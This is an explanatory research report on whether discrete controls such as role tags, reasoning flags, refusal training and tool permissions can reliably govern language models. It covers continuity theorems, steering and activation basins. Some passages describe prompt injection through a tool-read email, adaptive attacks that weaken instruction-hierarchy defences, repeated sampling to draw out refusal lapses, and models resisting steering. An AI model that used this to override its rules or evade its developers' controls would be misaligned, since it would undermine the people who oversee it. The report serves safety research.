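# Can Discrete Controls Reliably Govern Language Models with Continuous Internals?

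## What are discrete controls, and what would it take for them to govern a model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude combine such a network with a harness, the ordinary software that builds the network's input and acts on its output. Developers govern these systems largely through discrete controls, which are settings with a few separate values. For example, a message is labeled "system" or "user", reasoning is on or off, the assistant refuses or answers a request, and a tool is available or off limits.

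Between input and output, though, the network works only with long lists of real numbers, and its output is a probability distribution. It is therefore unclear whether a discrete control puts the network into a distinct internal state, as a switch does with a lamp, or only makes some behaviour more likely. If it only makes the behaviour more likely, a strong enough opposing influence elsewhere in the input can make it unlikely again. Anyone who relies on a control to stop a model from revealing a secret, or an agent from sending money, needs to know which of these it does.

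### From a chat to a sampled token

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives a small example with most of the relevant parts. A company's system message forbids sharing project details with outsiders. The user asks the assistant to respond to new emails. The assistant uses a tool to open the inbox and finds an email from an outsider asking when the next model will come out. That question would be plain data if the user had asked only for a summary, but because the user asked for replies, it becomes a request to act that conflicts with the system message.

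The harness stores this chat as a list of messages, each with a role and content. A chat template, a formatting recipe that comes with the model, joins the messages into one string and puts markers around each to show its role. *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's widely used software library, says the result is "still just a sequence of tokens". Although the chat models Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model, they use different markers, and each performs far worse with the wrong set. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

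Next, a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each with an index number. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a two-sentence system message followed by the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" comes to 29 tokens. The first three spell out the system tag. Real templates often reserve a control token for a tag, but either way the tag enters the network as any word does, as a number that selects a vector.

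That vector is the token's embedding. The textbook chapter *Transformers* gives its length as 12,288 numbers in the largest GPT-3 and 16,384 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. From there the token passes through a stack of layers, 96 in that GPT-3 and 126 in that Llama. The list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer is its activation, and the running activation that every layer takes input from and adds to is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as nothing more than a sum. After L layers it is

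v = embedding + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (a_L + f_L),

where a is the output of a layer's attention part and f the output of its feedforward part. Attention is the only component that moves information from one token to another. When the network processes the outsider's email, then, the tool tag in front of it can affect those words only through attention, as one contribution to a sum that all the other earlier tokens feed as well.

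At the last position, the network converts the final activation into a score u for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each token's e^u by the sum of e^u over all tokens. Sampling code picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text, and the network runs again. The loop stops when the model generates an end marker.

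### Where the four controls enter

The template adds role tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) defines a role as encoding who is speaking, how to interpret the content and what to generate next. Each role also has a rank, which is supposed to determine whose instruction the model follows when instructions conflict. In the email chat, the tool tag explicitly marks the outsider's question as not coming from the user.

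A mode flag selects how a model works. OpenAI's open-source model GPT-OSS has adjustable reasoning intensity, and according to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, the setting is in the system message. It is therefore input text like the rest. A harness can constrain the model more strongly by writing the opening of the answer itself. Hugging Face's guide explains that this closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model cannot continue inside it.

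Unlike the other controls, the refusal trigger has no marker. The content of the request sets it off, and the tendency to refuse comes from training. Jurafsky and Martin give a typical training example, which pairs a request for ways to obtain someone's social security number with a reply that declines on legal and ethical grounds. A later stage of training, preference alignment, raises the probability of responses that raters chose and lowers the probability of those they rejected. Both stages work by adjusting probabilities, though the developer may think of refusal as a yes-or-no rule.

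A developer can set an agent's tool permissions in the prompt or in software. An agent's tool calls are generated text. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the technical difference between an agent and a chat model is that an agent's set of possible tokens also includes actions. The developer can write in the system message that the assistant must not email outsiders, but this works only if the network's computation gives that sentence enough weight. Alternatively, the developer can have the harness check the recipient of every message before sending it. This check applies whatever the model generates, though software enforcement has its own limits.

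The main divide is between controls that the model has to interpret, such as role tags, refusal triggers, most mode flags and written permissions, and controls that other software enforces, such as a recipient check. The doubt about whether discrete controls can reliably govern a model with continuous internals concerns the first kind.

### Directions, probes and steering

Researchers study what a control does inside a network using directions, which are fixed vectors in activation space along which some concept or behaviour increases. The standard example, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, is that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen". Researchers usually find a direction by averaging the activations over examples that have a property and subtracting the average over examples that lack it.

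A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation v. A linear probe computes w·v + b, where the weights w and constant b are learned, and checks whether the result is above zero. Ye and colleagues trained role probes on identical web text wrapped in each of five role tags, so that only the tags could distinguish the classes.

Activation steering uses a direction to intervene. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation v with

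v + m·d,

where d is the direction and m the strength and sign of the push. The weights stay as they were. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for instance, the researchers add the vector at layer 40, at every token position, and always take the most probable next token, so that any difference between outputs comes from m alone. A run with m = 0 serves as the control. The number m has no common unit. That study scales d to length one, whereas *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps whatever length the subtraction produced, so equal values of m in the two can mean pushes of very different size. Steering is also patchy. A vector that makes sense on some inputs may fail, weaken or even reverse on others, according to earlier work that *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews.

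The linear representation hypothesis underlies all this. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes it as the claim that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) formalizes it, defining an activation as the sum of one vector for each concept present.

Zhang and McCoy point out that a plain sum of concepts loses structure. If the concepts are just 2, 1 and 7, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum. Roles have the same problem. A sum of "request to reveal the date", "user" and "tool" does not show whether the user or the tool made the request, so a network that handles roles properly needs some way to bind content to its source.

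*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) raises the other complication. It argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If the activations are rescaled so that the first coordinate doubles, a steering vector needs its first entry doubled to have the same effect as before, while a probe needs its first weight halved. So even a probe that identifies the role perfectly does not by itself provide the vector that would change it.

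### Regime or graded shift

A control might affect a model in one of two ways. It might produce a graded shift, a change in the probability of a behaviour that other influences can add to or cancel. This shift can be measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a behaviour divided by the probability of its absence. In a hypothetical example, a system rule adds 2 to the log-odds that the assistant answers in English, which raises the probability from 50% to 88%. If the user's request for French then subtracts 3, the probability falls to 27%. Alternatively, the control might put the model into a regime, a distinct internal state in which the user's request barely changes the probability.

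Continuous parts do not rule out discrete control. Every digital computer runs on continuous voltages, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), an engineering course text, explains how that can work, starting with an analog system that fails. In that system, a chain of blocks copies or inverts a picture encoded as voltages. Each block introduces a tiny error, and the errors accumulate until the picture blurs. No block can correct them, because a slightly wrong voltage is also a valid voltage for a slightly different picture.

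Digital circuits tolerate noise by using voltages to represent only 0 and 1, leaving a forbidden zone between the two ranges, and holding outputs to stricter limits than inputs. In the course's example of an inverter, a device must send a 0 at 0.5 volts or less, but the next device must accept anything up to 1 volt as a 0. Noise can therefore add up to half a volt to a 0, and the receiving inverter will still output a 1 at 3.5 volts or more. Each stage restores the signal before errors can accumulate. This requires nonlinear components in which, over part of the input range, a small change in input produces a larger change in output.

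Engineers impose those thresholds, but nobody imposes anything comparable on the residual stream. Layers add their outputs to this running sum, and Elhage and colleagues note that information persists there until some layer actively deletes it. The network has nonlinear parts, so training could produce something that restores a role signal layer by layer, but we would need measurements to know whether it has.

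The circuit suggests what to measure. A control creates a regime if it passes three tests:

- **Separation:** activations under two settings of the control can be told apart.
- **Sharpness:** behaviour is flat within each setting and changes abruptly between them.
- **Dominance:** other text in the input cannot undo the setting.

These working criteria are this report's own. Researchers did not design their experiments around them, and the experiments sometimes match them only loosely. Separation is the easiest to pass, since a tag is part of the input and almost any difference in input produces some difference in the activations. Sharpness is awkward to test because a role tag has no halfway value, so experimenters need a substitute they can increase gradually, such as the steering strength m.

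A control can pass the test of separation and still fail the test of dominance. Kariyappa and Suh gave Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT a system message telling it to answer only in English, inserted some harmless chat turns, and then had the user ask for a response in French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases with one inserted turn and in none with eight. Yet when the researchers asked the same model whether the request conflicted with its instructions, its answers were almost always right, even in the long chats. This is indirect evidence for separation, because they questioned the model rather than training a probe, but a model whose activations held no trace of the rule could hardly have answered correctly. Dominance fails outright, since harmless chat and a polite request were enough to override the rule.

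### Average and worst-case reliability

Average reliability is the share of ordinary cases in which a control works, while worst-case reliability is how well it holds up when someone searches for failures. Circuit designers can largely treat the two as one problem, because they can predict how large the noise will be and set their margins accordingly. Developers of language models have no such bound on what a person may type. If a control fails once in a thousand independent tries, an attacker who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, even without learning anything from the failures. An attacker who learns from each attempt should do better.

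Kariyappa and Suh tested a kind of safeguard in which the model checks a conversation for conflicting instructions or reviews its own draft. On OpenAI's GPT-5.3, the strongest version cut rule-breaking by 86% when the attacks were fixed in advance, but by only 45% when they adapted to the defence.

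## Can a continuous network behave like a switch?

A function is continuous if small enough changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. A standard transformer is continuous from its embeddings to its final probabilities, while an ideal switch jumps from one output to another. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) lists discontinuous decision boundaries among the things transformers fail to approximate reliably. Neither point rules out using a tag or flag to switch a model cleanly.

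Tokens are discrete, so a chat template inserts either a system tag or a user tag, never a blend of the two. The network only needs to behave correctly at those two tags' embeddings. It doesn't matter how gradually the output would change between them, because no text maps to the points in between.

A continuous function can be steep enough to act as a switch for most purposes. One example is 1/(1 + e^(−kx)), where k acts as a weight. With k = 1, moving x from −0.1 to 0.1 raises the output from 0.475 to 0.525. With k = 100, the same change in x raises it from 0.00005 to 0.99995.

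The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), self-attention has no overall limit on this ratio unless its inputs stay within a fixed region. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) reports that a model with 145 million parameters and an imposed limit of 10 reached 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline required raising the limit to 10^264. These limits are calculated by multiplying the worst cases of all the layers, so the trained network is probably nowhere near that steep, but a limit of 10^264 is too high to rule out switch-like behavior.

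In theory, a transformer can be a perfect switch. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to merge two transformers into one that a single marker token controls. The merged network computes exactly what the first transformer would until the marker appears, and exactly what the second would afterward. Rounding helps because limited-precision arithmetic turns a small enough attention weight into exactly zero, so the corresponding token contributes nothing. But Qiao and colleagues set the weights by hand, so their proof is no evidence that training would find such weights. Researchers would have to measure whether the activations of trained models fall into separate regions.

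### The continuity theorem

The more serious obstacle is the length of the input. Attention computes a weighted average over all the tokens so far, and in a long input one token's share of an average tends to be small. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a theorem. For a decoder-only transformer T with compact positional encoding, and for any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that

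if α and β have the same length and the same last token, and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, then ‖T(α) − T(β)‖ ≤ ε.

Here T(α) is the list of next-token probabilities after input α, and the double bars stand for the largest difference in any single probability.

"Decoder-only" means that each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, as in today's chat models. The positional encoding is the set of numbers that represents each token's position, and it is compact if those numbers stay within fixed bounds however long the input gets. Sinusoidal encodings and the widely used rotary encoding are both compact. The inputs must be of equal length because the theorem compares them position by position, and inserting one token would shift everything after it. δ depends on the network and on ε but not on the input's length, so the number of tokens that one can change without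 moving any probability by more than ε grows in proportion to that length.

In the proof, all the vectors involved stay within a fixed region, so every attention weight before normalisation lies between two positive constants, c and C, with c the smaller. At most δn of the n tokens differ, so together they receive at most a share δC/c of the attention. If δ is small enough, they barely change the average.

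The start of the input complicates this. Changing the first token can transform the activations of the next few tokens, which have little else to attend to, and their activations carry the change into the next layer. Pasten and colleagues therefore exclude a short initial stretch along with the changed tokens. At the remaining positions, the changed tokens are a small share of the preceding tokens, so the activations hardly change. The same argument then works for the next layer, with a slightly larger fraction excluded. The last token needs its exemption because its own activation feeds straight into the output without any averaging.

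This step separates the theorem from earlier results. In 2020 Michael Hahn showed that flipping one token changes the others by an amount proportional to 1/n, but only for encoders, in which every token attends to the whole input. Barbero and colleagues (2024) studied decoders, but only compared a sequence with the same sequence with its last token repeated. They also made an assumption about positional encoding that, according to Pasten and colleagues, no standard model satisfies.

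A second theorem, on isolation, follows from the first. A transformer "eventually learns" an infinite sequence if, from some length on, it always ranks the correct next token above every other by a fixed margin. Each sequence it learns has a neighbourhood in which it can learn no others, except those that differ from it in only finitely many places. For example, no single compact transformer can learn both an endless row of zeros and a row with a 1 at every prime-numbered position, because the two differ infinitely often but in a vanishing fraction of positions. Nor can one learn every periodic sequence, because a pattern with a 1 in every k-th place differs from all zeros in only 1/k of its positions, and that fraction shrinks toward zero as k grows. A transformer can avoid these limits only by giving up the fixed margin, which leaves its top-ranked tokens nearly tied.

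### Tests on real models

Pasten and colleagues gave a range of language models a sequence of 190 zeros to complete. They then flipped some of the first 189 to 1s at random, made 100 altered versions for each number of flips, and counted how often the predicted next token changed. One flip never changed the prediction in any model. With nine flips, about 5% of the sequence, almost every model still predicted 0 every time. Flips near the end had the most effect and flips near the start had almost none, which is a problem for system messages because they come at the start.

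This is weak evidence, since 0 is a sensible guess after 189 zeros and a single 1. Their other test is better because the right answer depends on the changed token. They took 100 Python functions and made a broken copy of each that differs in one token, such as "for" in place of an equals sign. After two worked examples, each model had to answer 1 if the code compiles and 0 if not. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave different answers to the two versions in 21% of the pairs, and Microsoft's phi-4 did so in none. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did much better but failed on at least 20% of the pairs.

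A model can also fail this test because it is bad at spotting syntax errors. The theorem applies equally to models of all sizes, but larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family did better than smaller ones, which suggests that skill accounts for a good part of the result. These models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, asking Gemma 3 4B to copy rows of varying length that were either all zeros or zeros with a 1 at the end. As the rows grew, the gap between the model's output probabilities for the two inputs shrank, and the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its turn early, but the trend matches the theorem's prediction.

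Newer models have a related problem. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models copy random strings almost perfectly, but sometimes write too many or too few letters when copying a long run of one letter. To copy the run correctly, the model must recognise exactly where to stop, and the text around that point looks the same as everywhere else.

### A fixed tag in a growing input

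None of these works tests a role tag, so applying their results to controls is an inference. Suppose two copies of a chat differ only in the tag on one message, which is a user tag in the first and a tool tag in the second. Each tag is three tokens long, which is about 10% of a 29-token prompt but only 0.003% of a 100,000-token agent session. As the session grows, this fraction eventually falls below any given δ, and from then on the next-token probabilities must be nearly the same for both tags. A compact transformer therefore cannot maintain a fixed difference in behaviour between the two tags at every length. The same goes for a system rule of fixed length, such as "never email outsiders", so in the limit harmless text alone is enough to defeat dominance.

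Developers can partly work around the theorem. If they repeat a rule every thousand tokens, its share of the input stays constant, so the theorem's limit on its influence doesn't shrink as the input grows. The theorem also doesn't apply to a control in the last position, but only for one step, because the next generated token takes that position.

Nobody knows how long an input must be before any of this matters, because δ isn't known for any practical model. A hypothetical attention head shows how much depends on the constants. If it weights each token of a three-token tag 100 times as heavily as any other token, the tag gets 23% of the attention in an input of 1,000 tokens and 0.3% in one of 100,000. If the tag's scores are instead 20 points above the rest, each of its tokens gets e^20, or about 485 million, times the weight of any other token. The tag then still gets over 99.99% of the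 attention at 100,000 tokens, and its share falls to half only at around 1.5 billion tokens.

Qiao and colleagues have since worked out how fast the influence must fade. If K tokens other than the last change, the scores move by at most

K · C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where n is the length of the input, L the number of layers and C a constant of the network (not the C of the earlier proof). Each layer after the first adds a factor of ln n, because tokens that have absorbed the change pass it on. The bound is tight, in that some specially built network reaches it up to a constant factor. But for a model with 32 layers, (ln n)^31/n keeps rising until n reaches e^31, about 29 trillion tokens, and only then starts to fall. At the lengths people use, this bound gives no reason to expect a tag to fade.

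That also makes the theorem an unlikely explanation for failures in short chats. When Gemma-4-31B-IT stopped following its English-only rule in Kariyappa and Suh's test, it could still report the conflict, so dilution had not erased the rule. This suggests the failure came more from training than from any mathematical limit.

### Ways around the theorem

The best-known workaround is to sharpen attention as the input grows. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes multiplying every attention score by s · ln n, where n is the number of tokens and s is a constant. A token whose score leads the others by g then gets n^(s·g) times the weight of each of them. There are about n other tokens, so if s·g is above 1, the leading token's share of attention approaches 100% rather than zero as the input grows. This breaks the compactness condition, since the multiplier has no upper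 bound. When Pasten and colleagues added this scaling to the models from their test with zeros, the predictions became markedly more sensitive to flips.

Real systems use similar length-dependent rescaling. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) calls it "widely used", although proposals for the multiplier range from √(log n) to (log n)². The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) describes long-context models whose attention scaling depends on how far the input exceeds the training length. So the theorem may not cover every deployed model.

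Normalisation can also break continuity. Transformers rescale their activations by dividing them by their spread, which can magnify an arbitrarily small difference to full size. Some theoretical constructions exploit this. In practice, transformers add a small constant to the variance before dividing, which keeps the operation continuous, but a constant of 0.00001 still allows magnification by a factor of about 300.

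Pasten and colleagues left open whether a transformer escapes the theorem's limits when its written-out reasoning can grow with the input. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer that reasons in writing can carry out any computation. However, its proof does not meet the theorem's conditions, because it scales attention by log n to get around the limits of soft attention and allows units that jump from 0 to 1.

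Qiao and colleagues close much of the gap for ordinary attention. Suppose two long inputs differ in a few tokens and require different answers. Until the first generated token where the outputs differ, the model has written the same text in both cases, so the contexts still differ only in the original few tokens, and they have grown longer. The model's next-token scores must therefore be almost equal in the two cases, so it cannot favour a different token in each by a fixed margin. Reasoning in writing may well help at practical lengths, as the results for o3-mini and o4-mini suggest, but it does not remove the limit.

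These limits apply to one fixed network that must handle inputs of any length. A developer who accepts a maximum length can do better. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a transformer that simulates an arbitrary computer program needs 5r/2 + 8 layers for texts of up to 2^r tokens, or 58 layers for about a million tokens. Guo and colleagues designed a small transformer that copies every string up to a chosen length, even highly repetitive ones, and stops in the right place. Their trained versions were nearly perfect up to about 5,000 tokens. They also proved that with some other positional encodings, rounding creates a worse problem than continuity does, because after enough repeats of a token, one more leaves the output scores exactly unchanged.

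### Rare lapses

Even if a control's influence never faded, the network could make an output token extremely unlikely but not impossible. Softmax makes a token's probability proportional to e^u, which is above zero for every finite score u.

Suppose that a reply can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance, and that the refusal's score is 10 points higher. The odds of compliance are e^−10, or about 4.5 in 100,000. Over 10,000 independent samples, the chance of at least one lapse is

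1 − (1 − 0.000045)^10,000 ≈ 36%.

The gap between the two scores is the log-odds of refusing, so anything in the input that narrows it makes a lapse more likely. If a persuasive request reduces the gap from 10 to 7, the odds of a lapse rise to about 9 in 10,000, and at least one lapse in 10,000 samples becomes almost certain. The gap also varies between requests. If it is 10 for 99% of requests and 3 for the rest, there should be about five lapses in 10,000, nearly all of them from that 1%.

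The risk of error adds up over long outputs in the same way. Veličković and colleagues note that if each of N tokens has at most a γ chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is at most N·γ. If γ is 4.5 in 100,000, the chance of an error in a 1,000-token answer is at most 4.5%.

Developers can reduce these odds at the sampling stage. Temperature divides all the scores before softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap from 10 to 20 and cuts the odds of a lapse to about 2 in a billion. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach a set threshold, say 95%. With a gap of 10, it would never sample the compliant reply. But if the gap falls below about 3, the refusal alone no longer reaches 95%, and compliance is possible again. Software outside the model can also forbid particular tokens outright.

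Greedy decoding is the most switch-like method because it always takes the token with the highest score. A lead of 0.001 then has the same effect as a lead of 10, and the random lapses caused by sampling disappear. From outside, the model behaves like a switch, since its output stays constant on either side of a tie and jumps at the tie. Each chosen token also re-enters the network as an exact embedding that carries no trace of how close the decision was, much as a digital gate cleans up a noisy voltage.

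Greedy decoding still chooses between graded scores, though, and does not move the point at which they tie. If a request takes 11 points off refusal's 10-point lead, compliance wins by 1 point. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would still produce a refusal about 27% of the time, while greedy decoding would comply every time anyone used that prompt. Greedy decoding does not avoid the continuity results either. Veličković and colleagues assume it in their main proof, and a model that confidently copies a long row of zeros will still miss the 1 at the end of a nearly identical row. Qiao and colleagues need a separate argument for models with no fixed margin, where the slightest lead decides the output. They show that if such a model has only a limited number of ways to write out its reasoning, training with a random element has zero probability of producing a network that is right on inputs of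 every length.

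## Do a model's activations fall into separate regions?

If a control can put a model into a distinct state, activation space should contain regions where small differences in activations barely change the output, separated by boundaries where they change it a great deal. Trained models seem to have such regions, but it is much less clear that any of them correspond to a role, a mode or a permission.

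### Flat, then a jump

The term "stable region" comes from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". After the first layer, they replaced the activation at the last position with the mixture

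A + α(B − A),

where A and B are the activations that the two prompts produce there. They ran the remaining layers for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final activation had moved from its value at α = 0.

For this pair, in the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the distance stays almost flat, jumps, and then flattens again. The gap between the scores of "quiet" and "a", the top predicted next words for the two prompts, follows much the same curve, so the model's predictions jump too. For similar prompts, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the line is nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations are in the same region. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because those models make more precise predictions even for near-synonyms.

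Training creates the regions. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. The jump got steeper as training went on, and it was steeper in larger models than in smaller ones within the OLMo and Qwen2 families (0.5 to 7 billion parameters). A path between two dissimilar prompts usually crosses only one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer change sign, so a single unit flipping doesn't explain the boundary.

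Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Google's Gemma. That exception may not hold for every Gemma model. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found flat stretches, or activation plateaus, in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. However, they used a different method, gradually turning an activation toward a chosen direction while keeping its length constant.

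*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that each successive layer of GPT-2 Large flattens the plateaus and sharpens the boundary between them. Freezing the outputs of the attention parts at their average values changed the curves little, but doing the same to the feedforward parts made the plateaus vanish. So training can produce the stage-by-stage restoring that digital circuits depend on. But the feedforward parts can only hold a token in the region it already occupies, and a role tag's influence has to arrive through attention.

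The correction also favours some directions over others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed activations along two directions at once and fitted the points where the plateau broke to

s₁^p + s₂^p = 1,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two pushes, each as a fraction of the push that breaks the plateau on its own. If only the overall size of a push mattered, p would be 2. A larger p means that a mixture has to go further than either direction alone. The median was 2.30 for directions that stand for a concept, such as gender or wealth, and 2.02 for random ones. At 2.30 an even mixture needs only about 5% more push, so the preference is small, though the researchers think imperfect estimates of the directions make it look smaller than it is. They also allow that plateaus may reflect some general robustness that models learn in training, and not error correction at all.

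### Basins and barriers

The fullest study of these regions so far is Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. Instead of a line between two activations, they send a circle through the network:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

Here x is a real activation, ‖x‖ its length, x̂ its direction, and u a direction at right angles to x̂. Every point on the circle has the same length as x, and θ = 0 gives x itself. The researchers pass the circle through one or more layers and measure how fast the output moves as θ increases. It moves quickly where the layers spread neighbouring activations apart (expansion) and slowly where they squeeze them together (compression). A basin is a slow stretch of the circle with faster stretches on both sides.

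Real activations lie in such basins, with the speed peaking roughly 90° away on either side. So do artificial activations with similar statistics, which the researchers made by shuffling coordinates among real activations or by drawing from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. Real and artificial activations differ when the researchers draw the circle through two of them and pass its points through several layers. The speed usually peaks between two real activations, forming a barrier, while two artificial ones tend to lie in the same basin.

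In tests on 128 pairs of real activations, barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the kind of artificial pair. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair, so 0.5 would be chance. These figures do not measure how well barriers separate two modes. The real activations came from random positions in random documents, so if almost any two of them have a barrier between them, there must be far more basins than any model has modes.

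The lengths of activations provide some evidence that the network corrects errors. Real activations generally get a little longer at each layer. Artificial ones often shrink at first, but after a few more layers they begin to grow at close to the natural rate, as if the network had moved them closer to real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that artificial activations lack the plateaus that surround real ones.

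"Attracting basin" is a loose term here. In physics, an attractor is a state that a system approaches when the same rule applies repeatedly. A transformer instead has a fixed, fairly small number of layers, each with its own weights. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) therefore argues that such terms apply only in a finite-time version. An activation that starts near a boundary may reach the output before the layers have settled it on either side. Farid also found that training makes each layer of the Pythia models stretch small disturbances more, which does not fit well with the idea that layers mainly absorb them.

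### Refusal and compliance

Finlayson and colleagues also looked for basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which they computed from harmful and harmless requests. They mapped the expansion around each token of the model's replies. When the model explained why the sky is blue, its tokens lay in basins on the compliance side, and many maps showed a second, shallower basin on the refusal side. When it refused to explain how to poison someone, the sides were reversed.

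They then asked the harmless question again and pushed only the first token of the reply into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer. The later tokens, which they had not touched, mostly fell into refusal basins too. Steering toward refusal normally applies a weaker push at every token.

One brief push had a lasting effect, which looks more like a regime than anything else in the research on regions. But the maps cover only two example requests, and the refusal's opening words could also explain why it persisted. Those words become part of the input, and the most likely continuation is more refusal. The paper reports no test in which the model received the same opening words without the steering, so it is unclear whether an internal state or the text kept the refusal going.

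*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) defines a basin over whole runs of generated text, so its definition includes this feedback. It also suggests that correct and false answers need not be equally stable. In a sweep over generation steps, interfering with a single step turned a correct answer into a false one 58–67% of the time, but turned a false answer into a correct one at most 29% of the time. If refusal and compliance differ as much in stability, a model could be easy to push out of one and hard to bring back.

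### Basins for languages

In larger experiments on language, Finlayson and colleagues computed steering vectors between English, Chinese and Greek from layer-16 activations on Wikipedia articles. Their maps show one basin per language, and the English basin is the largest. Along the line from English to Chinese, the model predicts English tokens when activations are in the English basin and Chinese tokens when they are in the Chinese basin.

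If steering works by carrying an activation into another basin, a push of fixed strength will sometimes stop short or overshoot. The researchers therefore chose the strength separately for each token, so that the activation landed on the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. They compared this with a fixed strength tuned on Wikipedia, using 10,000 tokens of other web text:

| How the strength was chosen | Chinese top prediction | Non-Chinese top prediction |
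|---|---|---|
| Fixed, tuned in advance | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adjusted to reach a basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The reported 4% increase in Chinese tokens and 19% reduction in others are relative changes. The absolute improvements are 3.1 and 1.6 percentage points, and about 1 point or less on Wikipedia text. Still, the method beats one tuned on outcomes, even though it picks a strength from the shape of the space without checking which token comes out. The basins must therefore be related to what the model does next.

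### One token or a whole mode

Activations might stay in a region for only one token. In the example from Janiak and colleagues, "very" and "in" are usually followed by different kinds of word, so the two regions may represent little more than whether an adjective or a noun phrase comes next. A mode flag would need a state that lasts through a reply of thousands of tokens, whatever the next word is.

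Languages are better candidates, because many different tokens share one basin. But in these three languages, the script of almost any word shows which language it is, so the model can infer the language again at every token. It can't infer a role this way, because the same sentence may come from a user or a tool.

Finlayson and colleagues also removed the context in some tests to isolate the feedforward parts, leaving only the marker that begins every sequence. The patterns of growth in length looked similar with the context left in, but the team also removed it when matching language basins to the model's predictions. A role tag is itself context, so a test without context can't show whether a tag far back in the chat keeps a later token in a particular basin.

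None of these studies of regions uses a model with more than about 9 billion parameters. Among the models that Janiak and colleagues tested, larger ones had sharper boundaries. Boundaries may be even sharper in frontier models, but that is an extrapolation.

### When correction works against a control

Error correction is as likely to remove a disturbance a developer wants as an unwanted one. If a system tag contributes only a little to a later token's activation, a plateau could absorb that contribution as if it were noise. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open model families. They suggest that this is one reason weak steering fails.

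Models can also correct the effects of steering in the text they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering every generated token toward the topic of body positions. The model began with standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability while the steering was still on. It recovered like this in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with under 1% for four smaller models. Instructing it to stop if it went off topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

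Part of this self-correction comes from the model reading the off-topic text already in its context. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening also corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases. But having on-topic text to continue explained only about half of the improvement after a correction. McKenzie and colleagues point out that such resistance could protect a model from hostile steering but could also block steering meant to make it safer.

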